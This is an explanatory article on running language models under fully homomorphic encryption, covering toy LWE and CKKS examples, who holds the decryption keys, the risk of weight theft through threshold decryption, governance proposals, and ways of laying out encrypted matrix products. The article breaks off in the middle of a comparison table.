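# Running neural networks under fully homomorphic encryption, and how far it scales

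## How a computer can calculate on data it cannot read

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) allows a computer to calculate on data without decrypting it. The computer receives encrypted data, called ciphertext, performs additions and multiplications on it, and returns more ciphertext. Only a holder of the secret key can turn the result back into readable plaintext. Craig Gentry's *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* compares this to a locked glovebox. A jeweller's workers can reach in through the gloves and assemble a ring from the gold and diamonds inside, but only the jeweller can open the box and take the ring out.

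Homomorphic encryption is attractive for AI models because the developer and the user each have something to protect. A developer wants to let a country or an organisation, the beneficiary, use its model without giving away the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, alter it or pass it on. *CryptoTensors* (2025), a paper on distributing models securely, lists theft and illegal redistribution among the threats. The beneficiary wants to protect its data, but if the model runs on the developer's servers, the beneficiary has to send its medical records or government papers there. Giving the beneficiary the weights would let it run the model on its own devices and keep control of its data, but the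 developer could no longer protect the weights.

Other methods can also keep both secrets. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which the UK AI Safety Institute tested an Anthropic model on a confidential biology dataset. The model and the dataset went into a secure enclave, a sealed-off computing environment that certifies which program it has run. Anthropic did not see the dataset, the institute did not see the weights, and the evaluation took under two hours. However, both sides had to trust the enclave's hardware, and Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026), in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, call such trust assumptions strong. Another method, secure multi-party computation, divides the work among several parties, who must exchange a lot of data.

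FHE would rely on a mathematical problem instead of an enclave's trusted chip. Kun (2026) writes in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* that the computer running the program gets no information about the inputs, the outputs or anything in between unless someone breaks the cryptography. Gentry pointed out that the user can also encrypt a description of the function, which for a neural network would include the weights. In principle, then, FHE offers both parties what they want, but it is doubtful how far it scales. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (September 2026) ran all 32 layers of a model with 8 billion weights under FHE, on an input of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). The largest open-weight models have a trillion weights or more.

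### A toy example

The basic encryption is simple enough to do by hand. Let all arithmetic run modulo 1000, so that only the last three digits of any result count, and let the secret key be s = 5. To encrypt a number m, first multiply it by a scale of 100. Then pick a random number a and a small random error e, and compute

b = −a·s + 100·m + e (mod 1000).

The ciphertext is the pair (a, b). For m = 2, with a = 123 and e = 1, the sum is −615 + 200 + 1 = −414, which is 586 modulo 1000, so the ciphertext is (123, 586). For m = 3, with a = 47 and e = −2, the ciphertext is (47, 63).

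The keyholder decrypts by computing a·s + b. The first ciphertext gives 615 + 586 = 1201, or 201 modulo 1000, and dividing by the scale gives 2.01. The second gives 298, or 2.98. The errors are in the last digits, so they have little effect on the results.

Someone who knows neither the key nor the two numbers can now add the two pairs position by position, which gives (170, 649). The keyholder computes 850 + 649 = 1499, keeps 499, and reads off 4.99, which is about 5. The key is also 5, but this is a coincidence.

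Without the error, the scheme would be insecure. The first ciphertext would have been (123, 585), and an eavesdropper who guessed that it stood for 2 could find the key by solving 123·s = 615 (mod 1000), whose only solution is s = 5. With an error anywhere between −2 and 2, the same guess leaves five candidates for the key: 444, 631, 818, 5 and 192. These are far apart, so even a small mistake about the error gives a key far from the right one. The random a also makes two encryptions of the same number look different, so an observer cannot tell that they match.

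A toy with a thousand possible keys still falls to anyone who tries them all. Real schemes use a secret made of many numbers, and their security rests on a problem called learning with errors (LWE), which Regev, in *The Learning with Errors Problem*, illustrates with four unknowns and arithmetic modulo 17. The first of the equations is

14s₁ + 15s₂ + 5s₃ + 2s₄ ≈ 8 (mod 17),

and each one is correct only to within 1. The task is to find the secret, here (0, 13, 9, 11). In general there are n unknowns and a modulus q. The solver may ask for any number of equations with random coefficients, each with a small random error added to its right-hand side. If the equations were exact, about n of them would do, and the school method of eliminating one unknown after another would find the answer quickly. But elimination works by combining equations, and every combination also combines their errors,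 until almost no information remains. At the time of Regev's survey the best known algorithm took time exponential in n. Regev had also proved that solving LWE is as hard as certain long-studied problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

### Why multiplication is the scarce resource

Adding the two ciphertexts left an error of −1, no worse than before, but multiplying them causes two problems. The values under the encryption are 201 and 298, and their product is 59,898. The scales also multiply, to 10,000, so the product represents about 5.99, close to the right answer of 6. But arithmetic modulo 1000 keeps only 898, so the answer is lost. The error also grows, from 1 and −2 to −102, because each error is multiplied by the other number.

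The product 59,898 fits if the modulus is raised to 1,000,000. The computer can then divide everything by 100, including the modulus, which leaves about 599 at the old scale of 100 and brings the error back to about −1. This step is called rescaling, and it works like rounding off after an ordinary multiplication. But it also reduces the modulus to 10,000, and multiplying by 2 once more would give about 120,000, which no longer fits. A starting modulus of 100,000,000 would have left room for that second multiplication, but not for a third.

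Cryptographers count this budget in levels. Each multiplication takes a ciphertext down one level, but only successive multiplications add up. A thousand products computed in parallel use one level, while computing x⁸ by squaring three times uses three. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains that security limits how large the initial modulus can be for a ciphertext of a given size. A long calculation therefore eventually runs out of levels and needs bootstrapping, the most computationally demanding operation, which restores levels by carrying out the decryption itself under encryption.

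It also matters what one multiplies by. To triple an encrypted number, the computer just triples both halves of the pair: (123, 586) becomes (369, 758), which decrypts to 603, or 6.03. A fractional multiplier such as 0.37 first needs a scale of its own, so it costs a level, but the work stays simple. This is plaintext-ciphertext multiplication. With two ciphertexts, the computer has to multiply out

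(a₁·s + b₁)(a₂·s + b₂),

and the result contains a term in s². It now has three parts instead of two, and without further treatment it would keep growing. To bring it back to two parts, the computer needs what amounts to an encryption of s² under s, which the keyholder prepares beforehand. Keys of this kind are called evaluation keys. They are public and do not allow anyone to decrypt, but for a language model they run to tens of gigabytes, and every use of one is slow. So ciphertext-ciphertext multiplication is the dearer kind.

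### Packing thousands of numbers into one ciphertext

Encrypting only one number per ciphertext would be impractical for a model with billions of weights. Ring-LWE, a structured variant of LWE, addresses this by using polynomials in place of lists of unrelated random numbers. Key size typically grows with n² in plain LWE but roughly with n in ring-LWE, where the fast Fourier transform also speeds up the arithmetic. Regev's survey reports that nobody knew how to exploit the extra structure, but that the hardness of ring-LWE was less well understood.

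CKKS, the scheme behind most encrypted language-model work, uses ring-LWE. Its encryption formula is the same as in the toy example, (a, −a·s + m + e), except that each letter now stands for a polynomial, typically with 65,536 coefficients. An encoding step writes a list of 32,768 numbers into the message polynomial so that adding or multiplying two polynomials adds or multiplies their lists position by position. Each position is called a slot, so a single operation on ciphertexts performs the same calculation in all 32,768 slots at once.

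A matrix product adds up many products, so it has to combine values from different slots, which do not mix by themselves. Rotation makes this possible by shifting the whole list by some number of places. If four slots hold p, q, r and t, rotating by two places and adding the result to the original gives p+r, q+t, p+r and q+t. Rotating that by one place and adding again puts the full sum in every slot. Rotation uses up no level, but it scrambles the secret key along with the data. Correcting this requires an evaluation key for that rotation distance, so rotations are worth avoiding almost as much as ciphertext-ciphertext multiplications.

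The computer also cannot make decisions that depend on the data, because it cannot see them, and no method of packing changes this. An ordinary program can look up one entry in a table and ignore the others, but a program running under encryption has to touch every entry, as Gentry noted, because skipping some would reveal that they were irrelevant. The length of the output must be fixed in advance for the same reason.

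### From Gentry's construction to CKKS

Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos suggested the idea in 1978, shortly after the invention of RSA, an encryption method whose ciphertexts anyone can multiply together. For three decades nobody had a workable scheme for arbitrary calculations. Gentry (2009), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices*, found one in three steps. He first proved that a scheme only needs to be able to evaluate its own decryption procedure plus one more operation, because it can then refresh its ciphertexts indefinitely, which is called bootstrapping. He then built a scheme on lattices that could almost do this. Finally, he had the encrypter do part of the decryption work in advance, which made decryption simple enough for the scheme to evaluate. An early implementation took about 30 minutes for each basic operation on bits, according to LIMSWiki's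 *Homomorphic encryption*. Later schemes based on LWE kept bootstrapping but no longer needed the third step, as *A Tutorial Introduction to Lattice-based Cryptography and Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) explains. In *CryptoNets*, Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues (2016) presented a neural network that recognised encrypted images of handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. Lauter, a co-author, describes this in *Private AI* (2021) as the first demonstration that neural networks could run on homomorphically encrypted data. In 2017 Cheon, Kim and colleagues published CKKS, named after the authors' initials, in *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers*.

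*TFHE-SBC* (2025) notes that all the main schemes in use today are based on LWE or its ring version. The schemes differ in what they encrypt and how they handle the error.

| Scheme | What one ciphertext holds | Treatment of the error | Good at | Trouble with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKKS | Thousands of real numbers | Accepts it as rounding error | Approximate sums and products on long lists | Every other function needs a polynomial in its place |
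| BGV and BFV | Many whole numbers | Keeps it apart from the message and removes it at decryption | Exact whole-number arithmetic | Rounding is difficult, so numbers grow with each multiplication |
| TFHE | Usually one small integer or bit | Clears it at each refresh | Looking up any function in a table while refreshing | Little room for long lists, so matrix products are slow |

In the toy example, a BFV user would round 2.01 to exactly 2, while a CKKS user would accept 2.01 as close enough. Accepting the error makes rescaling possible, because the error sits in the number's lowest digits and shrinks along with it. Cheon and colleagues showed that the size of the modulus a calculation needs then grows in proportion to the number of successive multiplications, where earlier methods needed exponential growth or computationally intensive extra procedures.

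Neural networks suit this trade-off because they already run on rounded numbers. Park and colleagues simulated the errors of encrypted arithmetic in Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. Errors of about one part in 4,000 left its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, at 5.49, the same as in ordinary arithmetic. TFHE has an advantage with awkward functions because it can look up their values. But most of the work in a language model is multiplying very large matrices, and for that the 32,768 slots of CKKS are a bigger advantage.

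### What a language model has to compute

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token of the text into a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-3-8B. A prompt of 128 tokens becomes a table of 524,288 numbers, enough to fill sixteen CKKS ciphertexts. According to Lim and colleagues, in most encrypted systems the user's device converts the tokens to numbers before encrypting them. The table then passes through a stack of layers that share the same design.

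Each layer begins with attention, the part in which tokens draw information from one another. The model multiplies the table by three weight matrices to get queries Q, keys K and values V, and then computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V,

where d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The last product uses those shares to take a weighted average of the values. Llama-3-8B does this in 32 parallel "heads" per layer.

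When only the prompt is encrypted, multiplying by the weight matrices is a plaintext-ciphertext operation, which takes less computation than a ciphertext-ciphertext one. Multiplying Q and K is ciphertext-ciphertext because both come from the prompt. If the weights are encrypted too, every matrix product in the model becomes ciphertext-ciphertext.

After attention comes a feed-forward network, which in Llama-3-8B expands each token's list from 4,096 numbers to 14,336, applies an activation function to each number, and shrinks the list again. The activation function is a smooth curve that keeps negative numbers close to zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. Each layer also contains normalisation steps, which divide a token's numbers by their typical magnitude to bring them to a standard size. An ordinary chip routinely computes exponentials, divisions, square roots and activation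 functions, but CKKS provides only addition, multiplication and rotation.

At the end of the stack, one more matrix product gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks the token with the highest score, or turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random, then adds that token to the text and starts again. Processing the prompt in one pass is called prefill, and producing the answer token by token is called decoding. Because each token draws only on those before it, the keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so the model stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. Under encryption, the chosen token is a ciphertext. The computer must either send it back to the keyholder after every step or turn it into its list of 4,096 numbers without knowing which token it is.

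## Deciding what to encrypt and who holds the key

In the toy example, one person encrypted the numbers, kept the key and read the result. When the developer and the beneficiary are different parties, somebody has to decide whose data to encrypt, whose machines run the computation, and who holds the secret key. These choices determine who can read what and who can switch the service off.

There are three main arrangements. In a hosted arrangement, the beneficiary encrypts its prompts and sends them to a machine that holds the weights in readable form. In a local arrangement, the beneficiary runs the model on its own machines but has only encrypted weights. In an outsourced arrangement, a third party runs the model on its machines, with both the weights and the prompts encrypted.

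| Arrangement | What the developer sees | What the machine's operator sees | What the beneficiary sees | Who can stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | The weights | The weights, and the length and timing of requests | Its prompts and the answers | The operator |
| Local | The weights, and any answers it helps to decrypt unmasked | The operator is the beneficiary | Its prompts and the answers, with the weights only as ciphertext | The keyholders |
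| Outsourced | The weights, and any answers it helps to decrypt unmasked | Ciphertexts, and the length and timing of requests | Its prompts and the answers | The operator and the keyholders |

### Encrypted prompts on a machine that can read the weights

Most research on encrypted language models uses the hosted arrangement. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a framework for running models on encrypted data across several graphics processors, makes the usual assumptions. The server holds the weights in plaintext, and only the user can decrypt the answer. Both sides follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from it. The server still learns how long the prompt is and how many tokens the model generates. *Cerium* is not designed to stop users from copying the model by studying its answers, or a dishonest server from returning wrong ones.

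This protects the prompts well, but the encryption does nothing for the weights. They are only as safe as the host's ordinary security. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026), which describes an encrypted run of a model that reads DNA, puts it this way: 

*Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* describes a system in which the user's computer also does part of the calculation, by decrypting intermediate results, working on them and encrypting them again. This makes the weights even less safe, because the user sees the input and output of each segment of the model. If a segment multiplies its input by a matrix, a user with enough input-output pairs can solve for the matrix by ordinary regression.

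The operator can also refuse requests at any time, and the beneficiary then has nothing to run elsewhere. ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a policy paper for the G7, calls access to AI "fragile and reversible" because a small number of providers can withdraw it. If the beneficiary hosted the model, it would avoid this problem but would have the readable weights.

### Why one key opens both the answers and the weights

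The local arrangement seems to solve this. The beneficiary has the machines and the encrypted weights, so its prompts never leave the building. But nearly every multiplication by the weights is then between two ciphertexts, which takes more computation than multiplying a ciphertext by a plaintext.

The harder problem is letting the beneficiary read the encrypted answer, because it needs the developer's key to do so, and that key also decrypts the weights. Suppose the developer's key is 5 and the model has a single weight, 2, which the developer has encrypted as (123, 586). The beneficiary's prompt is the number 3, so its machine triples the ciphertext to (369, 758), which the key decrypts to 6.03. With the same key, the beneficiary could also decrypt (123, 586), which is stored on its disk, and recover the weight.

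The outsourced arrangement has the same difficulty, because an ordinary FHE scheme can only combine ciphertexts made under the same key. E2DM, an early system for running encrypted neural networks on encrypted images, therefore relied on a third party to hold the single key, as Chen, Dai and colleagues (2019) point out in *Efficient Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Packed Ciphertexts*. That third party could decrypt the model, the images and the results. The hosted arrangement avoids the problem only because its weights are unencrypted, so the beneficiary can safely hold the key.

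### Giving each party its own key

Multi-key FHE allows a computer to combine ciphertexts made under different keys. Suppose the developer again encrypts 2 under the key 5, as (123, 586), while the beneficiary encrypts 3 under its own key, 7, as (47, 969). To add them, the computer keeps the two random parts side by side and adds only the last parts, which gives (123, 47, 555). Decryption now needs both keys:

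123·5 + 47·7 + 555 = 1499,

or 499 modulo 1000, which stands for 4.99. The developer can compute its term, 615, and send it to the beneficiary, which does the rest in private. In practice the developer first adds random noise to its term, for the same reason that encryption needs an error.

Multiplication is harder because the result involves the product of the two secret keys, and neither party can prepare an evaluation key for that product on its own. In Chen and colleagues' method, each party publishes its own material separately, and the computer then combines it. Multiplication takes longer with more keys. In one of their settings, a CKKS multiplication took 59 milliseconds with one key, 165 with two and 1,845 with eight.

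In a test of the method on a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the model's owner and the image's owner encrypted their data under separate keys, and a laptop acting as the cloud server classified an image in about 1.8 seconds. Accuracy was about 98.4%, the same as without encryption. Even if the server conspired with one owner, the two could not decrypt the other owner's data. This is a working example of the outsourced arrangement, but the network had only about 55,000 weights.

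With multi-key FHE, the beneficiary doesn't hold the key to the weights, but the developer has to contribute to every decryption. If the developer stops, the beneficiary can't decrypt any of the outputs.

### Splitting the key among several keyholders

Threshold decryption spreads this power over several keyholders. The parties fix one joint key in advance and everyone encrypts under it, whereas in multi-key FHE the combined key depends on whose data goes into the calculation (Mouchet, Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues, 2021, *Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption from Ring-Learning-with-Errors*).

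A common way to split a key is Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose the key is 5, the height of the line 5 + 4x at x = 0. Three keyholders receive the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 9, 13 and 17. Any two keyholders can work out the line, and so the key, but one alone cannot. Two keyholders can also decrypt without putting the key together. For the ciphertext (123, 586), the first computes 123·9 = 1107 and the second 123·13 = 1599. Doubling the first number and subtracting the second gives 615, which is 123·5, the term that decryption needs. A scheme that requires 16 keyholders instead of two replaces the line with a curve that takes 16 points to determine. Real schemes again add noise to each contribution.

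*HE-OFT* (2026), a system for training a model jointly on several parties' data, uses threshold decryption with CKKS. The parties generate the public key and the evaluation keys together, so nobody has the whole secret key. The design allows any threshold of two or more parties, but the implementation requires every party to take part.

*Tulva* (Cini, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme with up to 512 keyholders, any 16 of whom can decrypt without being online at the same time. The part of each keyholder's work that uses their secret share took 3.7 milliseconds, after half a second of preparation that anyone can do. However, the scheme does not directly fit CKKS. It also relies on a trusted dealer to generate the key and hand out the shares, and the dealer could keep a copy of the key. The paper leaves an efficient way of removing the dealer to future work.

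A few milliseconds per keyholder would hardly matter compared with the time a language model takes to run under encryption. Who the keyholders are, and whether they will keep answering requests for years, would matter much more.

### Converting answers to the beneficiary's key

If the keyholders decrypt an answer, they can read it, so they can instead convert the encrypted answer to the beneficiary's key. In *HE-OFT*, enough parties acting together can turn a ciphertext under the joint key into one that only a chosen party can decrypt. *Computing Blindfolded on Data Homomorphically Encrypted under Multiple Keys* (2020), a survey, describes a similar step for multi-key schemes.

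The keyholders have to carry out each conversion themselves, so the beneficiary still needs them. A permanent conversion key would let the beneficiary work without them, but it would also expose the weights. Such a key works on any ciphertext encrypted under the old key, including the encrypted weights, so the beneficiary could convert the weights and read them with its own key. It could also recover the old secret key directly, because a conversion key is essentially the old secret key encrypted under the new one.

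### Functional encryption and program obfuscation

Two other cryptographic ideas would, in theory, let the system run day to day without the keyholders. Functional encryption provides keys that reveal only the result of a particular calculation on the encrypted data. A beneficiary with such a key could learn the model's answer to its prompt and nothing else about the weights. Program obfuscation turns a program into one that gives the same results but hides its inner workings. The developer could put the secret key inside an obfuscated program that decrypts only finished answers.

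Either functional encryption or obfuscation would come close to what both sides want. *OML* (2024) names the broader goal of distributing a model openly while its owner keeps control of its use, and sets out theoretical limits and sufficient conditions for it. For a language model, though, both techniques are much further from use than FHE. The efficient forms of functional encryption handle simple calculations such as weighted sums, while general-purpose obfuscation is still mostly theoretical and needs far more computing resources than FHE. With either technique, the developer would also be unable to withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous, unless the developer had built in a way to do so.

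### Does anyone hold the plaintext?

A system of this kind is meant to keep everyone except the developer from getting the model's weights in readable form, unless enough keyholders conspire to decrypt them. The developer is an exception because it had the weights when it trained the model.

If any t of N keyholders can decrypt, then any t of them with a copy of the encrypted weights can recover the model and publish it. Any N − t + 1 of them can stop the service by refusing to decrypt, because that leaves only t − 1. For a fixed N, raising t therefore makes a leak harder but a cut-off easier.

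| Keyholders needed to decrypt | Number who can release the weights | Number who can stop the service |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 16 of 512 | 16 | 497 |

Making the weights public is the more serious failure because it can't be undone, whereas keyholders who have cut off a beneficiary can change their minds. A developer will therefore want a high threshold, while a beneficiary worried about being cut off will want a low one.

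Giving the beneficiary some of the key shares does not settle the conflict. If it holds three of nine shares and decryption requires five, it needs two more keyholders to read an answer. The same two could help it decrypt the weights. An agreement could forbid this, but decryption works the same way for both.

Keyholders can also fail by accident, for instance because of a lost key or a network fault. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a related proposal in which several parties would have to approve a training run cryptographically. It reports that no prototype exists and that open questions include how to choose the signatories and what to do when one does not respond.

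### Private answers and disguised weights

The keyholders could try to prevent theft by checking that each ciphertext they decrypt is an answer, but they would have to read it, and the beneficiary wants its answers kept private.

The beneficiary can hide an answer by adding a random number to the ciphertext before the keyholders decrypt it. In the toy example, the value under the encrypted answer was 499. If the beneficiary adds 730, the keyholders find 229 modulo 1000 and learn nothing about the answer. The beneficiary then subtracts 730 and recovers 499. But if the beneficiary instead submits the encrypted weight, whose underlying value is 201, and adds 28, the keyholders again find 229 and cannot tell that they have helped to decrypt the model.

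Converting answers to the beneficiary's key has the same weakness, because the keyholders never see what they convert. Keeping a list of the weight ciphertexts and refusing to open them would not help much, since the beneficiary can add two of them together, or add an encryption of zero to one, and get a ciphertext that is not on the list. The keyholders could instead require the beneficiary to prove that each ciphertext came from a proper run of the model, but the proof would be another heavy computation on top of the encrypted one.

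Without a proof, the keyholders can still limit how much they open. Take a model with 816 billion weights of 16 bits each. If the keyholders open whole CKKS ciphertexts, each with 32,768 slots, a thief can put one weight in every slot and needs

816,000,000,000 / 32,768 ≈ 25 million decryptions.

If they open only the number of the chosen token, 17 bits are enough for a vocabulary of up to 131,072 tokens. The thief then needs

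816,000,000,000 × 16 / 17 ≈ 770 billion decryptions.

A service that produces 1,000 tokens a second, with one decryption per token, performs 25 million decryptions in about seven hours and 770 billion in 24 years. If a cautious thief hid one false request among every nine honest ones, the theft would take about three days in the first case and more than 240 years in the second.

What the keyholders agree to decrypt therefore matters a great deal. In the simplest design, they receive the scores for the whole vocabulary and the recipient picks the highest, but this requires decrypting whole ciphertexts. Sending them only a token number means choosing the token under encryption, which takes more computation. The keyholders would also have to make sure that a ciphertext has no room for anything beyond the token number's 17 bits, for instance by discarding the other slots and adding enough noise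 to mask any extra digits.

These figures assume the thief wants every weight at full precision. Engineers often round weights to 4 bits with a modest loss of quality, and a thief who accepted that loss would need a quarter as many decryptions, which would take about six years instead of 24. The model's genuine answers also leak information, because a rival can train its own model on them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists defending against such copying through ordinary queries as an unsolved problem, and encrypting the weights does not address it.

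### What governance writers have proposed

The idea of controlling a model through its key is older than today's large language models. In the tutorial *Building Safe A.I*, Andrew Trask trained a small neural network with encrypted weights. He argued that the encryption would protect the network from theft, and that a human with the secret key could unlock either the whole network or single predictions.

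Trask also worked with Martic, Leike and colleagues on *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018), which considers how several parties can control the use of an encrypted model by sharing its key. Martic and colleagues put the overhead of homomorphic encryption at more than a thousandfold per multiplication and ruled it out for training large networks. They proposed giving each party some of the model's layers instead, and measured how much retraining a party would need to replace the layers it lacked. This takes much less computation, but its security depends on how hard that retraining is.

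*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a company and the public, or several funders, might govern a model jointly, and compares this to a safety-deposit box that takes several keys. Its main technical example, however, is secure multi-party computation, and it describes homomorphic encryption as computationally heavy even for fairly simple tasks. It also warns that any overseer needs oversight, which applies to keyholders too. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* raises the possibility of encrypting a model so that its results can be decrypted only with every party's key. It cites slowdowns of about a hundredfold for encrypted deep learning and calls for proofs of concept.

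These proposals mostly aim to stop anyone from using a model without the others' consent. A beneficiary that wants guaranteed access needs a way to stop the others from withholding consent. Structured access, which lets people use a model through a controlled interface without giving them the weights, doesn't provide this either. Bluemke and colleagues consider the owner's ability to withdraw access if a model proves harmful an advantage, but for the beneficiary that ability is the risk.

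Proposals for sharing the benefits of AI tend to rely on means other than encryption. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* includes sharing computing power, training programmes and datasets among its options. ECFR recommends binding access rights, continuity clauses and jointly governed infrastructure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes either giving participating states access through a central interface or transferring the model to a licensed organisation on their territory. Encrypted weights on a beneficiary's machines would fall between those two options.

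People who want something that works now have usually turned to hardware. OpenMined, where Trask works, argues for shared governance through secure enclaves in *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate*, and it took part in the enclave trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes encrypting weights so that only particular chips can decrypt and run them. The chip replaces the keyholders, so no committee has to approve each answer, but someone who physically breaks into the chip may be able to extract its key. Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice*, see enclaves as the choice for large-scale use today and FHE as a long-term goal.

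Very few people have tried running a language model with encrypted weights. One hobby project, *fhe-llm-demo*, uses a model with a vocabulary of 65 tokens and 20 memorised questions and answers. The model represents each token with 16 numbers and fills only 1,024 of a ciphertext's 32,768 slots. When asked "what do cows drink", it returned "milk" after 50 seconds on a remote machine that could read neither the question nor the weights. The same user held the weights, the question and the secret key, so the project did not have to hide a developer's weights from a separate user.

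## Arranging the matrix multiplications

CKKS has no operation for multiplying matrices, so engineers build every matrix product from slotwise additions, slotwise multiplications and rotations. The layout, meaning which number goes into which slot, determines how many rotations and levels the product uses.

### A four-by-four example

*Network and Compiler Optimizations for Efficient Linear Algebra Kernels* (Garimella, Neda and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that multiplies a plaintext weight matrix by the encrypted list (1, 2, 3, 4). The matrix has the rows (1, 2, 3, 4), (5, 6, 7, 8), (9, 10, 11, 12) and (13, 14, 15, 16), so the correct product is (30, 70, 110, 150).

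The obvious approach takes one row at a time. Multiplying the top row by the list, slot by slot, gives (1, 4, 9, 16). Two rotations, each followed by an addition, then put the sum, 30, in every slot, so four rows take eight rotations. The computer also has to multiply each result by a mask of ones and zeros to keep 30 in one slot, 70 in the next and so on, which uses up a second level.

The diagonal method reads the weights along the diagonals of the matrix instead, wrapping around at the edge. It multiplies each diagonal by a rotated copy of the list and adds up the products.

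| Diagonal of the matrix | Rotated list | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 6, 11, 16 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 12, 33, 64 |
| 2, 7, 12, 13 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 4, 21, 48, 13 |
| 3, 8, 9, 14 | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 9, 32, 9, 28 |
| 4, 5, 10, 15 | 4, 1, 2, 3 | 16, 5, 20, 45 |
| Sum | | 30, 70, 110, 150 |

Each answer is already in its own slot, so this takes three rotations, one level and no mask. A d × d matrix takes d − 1 rotations, which is still 4,095 for a width of 4,096.

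The baby-step giant-step method needs fewer rotations because it shares them between diagonals. In the example, it uses two instead of three. The computer first rotates the list by one place to make the copy (2, 3, 4, 1). The top two diagonals are multiplied as before, and their products add up to (5, 33, 81, 77). For the other two, the programmer shifts the weights by two places in advance, to (9, 14, 3, 8) and (10, 15, 4, 5). The computer multiplies the first of these by the original list and the second by the rotated copy, then adds the products to get (29, 73, 25, 37). It rotates that total by two places to get (25, 37, 29, 73), and adds (5, 33, 81, 77) to get the correct answer, (30, 70, 110, 150).

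The saving grows with the size of the matrix. With d diagonals in n₂ groups of n₁, the computer performs n₁ − 1 small rotations of the list and n₂ − 1 large rotations of the group totals. Since n₁ times n₂ is d, the total number of rotations is smallest when both are √d, which gives about 2√d rotations, or 126 for d = 4,096. Shifting the weights adds no encrypted operations because it happens before the run.

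Garimella and colleagues tested this on the matrix that expands each token's list in Llama-3-8B's feed-forward network. An improved version of the row method took 24,579 rotations and 947 seconds on a CPU, while baby-step giant-step took 272 rotations and 69 seconds. The row method's one advantage is that it needs few evaluation keys, because it rotates only by powers of two. Baby-step giant-step needs a key for each of its rotation distances.

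### What a key switch does

Rotations are slow because each one leaves its result encrypted under an altered version of the secret key, and a step called a key switch has to convert the result back to the original key.

In the toy scheme from the introduction, suppose the old key is 5, the new key is 7, and the ciphertext is (123, 586), which stands for 2. Decryption needs the term 123·5, so the computer has to replace it with something the key 7 can decrypt. The keyholder could publish an encryption of 5 under the key 7, and the computer could multiply it by 123, but this would also multiply the encryption's error by 123, which would ruin a message whose scale is only 100.

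The keyholder therefore encrypts 5,000 instead of 5, and works modulo 1,000,000 instead of 1,000. With 321,457 as the random part and an error of 1, the evaluation key is (321457, 754802). Multiplying both halves by 123 gives (539211, 840646), and dividing by 1,000 and rounding gives (539, 841). The division also makes the error tiny. The computer then adds the old 586 to the second half, giving the ciphertext (539, 427) modulo 1,000. Under the key 7, this decrypts to 539·7 + 427 = 4200, which is 200 modulo 1,000 and stands for 2.

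A ciphertext-ciphertext multiplication includes the same step, with s² as the old key. In a real scheme, the 123 is a polynomial with 65,536 very large coefficients, and the evaluation key is larger than the ciphertext. The computer has to fetch the whole key from memory. Garimella and colleagues measured only about 0.1 integer operations for each byte moved to or from memory, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data.

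### Layouts for a whole prompt

A prompt of 128 tokens is a table instead of a single list, which allows other layouts. In *MOAI*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give each column of the table its own ciphertext, which holds one feature for every token. The weight matrix applies the same weights to every token, so each column of the result is a weighted sum of whole ciphertexts and takes no rotations to compute. However, 128 tokens fill only 128 of a ciphertext's 32,768 slots, so the layout is efficient only if 256 such prompts share the ciphertexts.

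This doesn't work for the attention scores, where both matrices are encrypted. Garimella and colleagues computed such products by copying a column of one matrix and a row of the other across the slots, multiplying them, and repeating this for every column. Multiplying two 64-by-64 matrices this way takes 64 ciphertext-ciphertext multiplications and 894 rotations. It took 67 seconds when the inputs had two levels left and 172 seconds when they had ten, because a ciphertext with more levels has a larger modulus and so contains more data. The number of levels therefore affects the time of every operation, as well as how often the model needs bootstrapping.

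The result of one product also has to be in the right layout for the next, or rearranging it will take further rotations. Much of the work on encrypted transformers has gone into avoiding this. Most of it uses BERT-Base, an older language model with about 110 million weights that analyses text instead of generating it. THOR, a 2025 system for BERT-Base, packs matrices by their diagonals. *Tricycle* (Lim, Kalagi and colleagues, 2025) packs several matrices together, which suits the parallel attention heads. *ELLMo* (Guzelhan, Daksha and colleagues, 2026) builds the splitting and merging of the heads into the matrix product.

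| System | Rotations | Levels | Slots and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| THOR | Fewer than earlier systems | Two per matrix product | Handles one prompt at a time |
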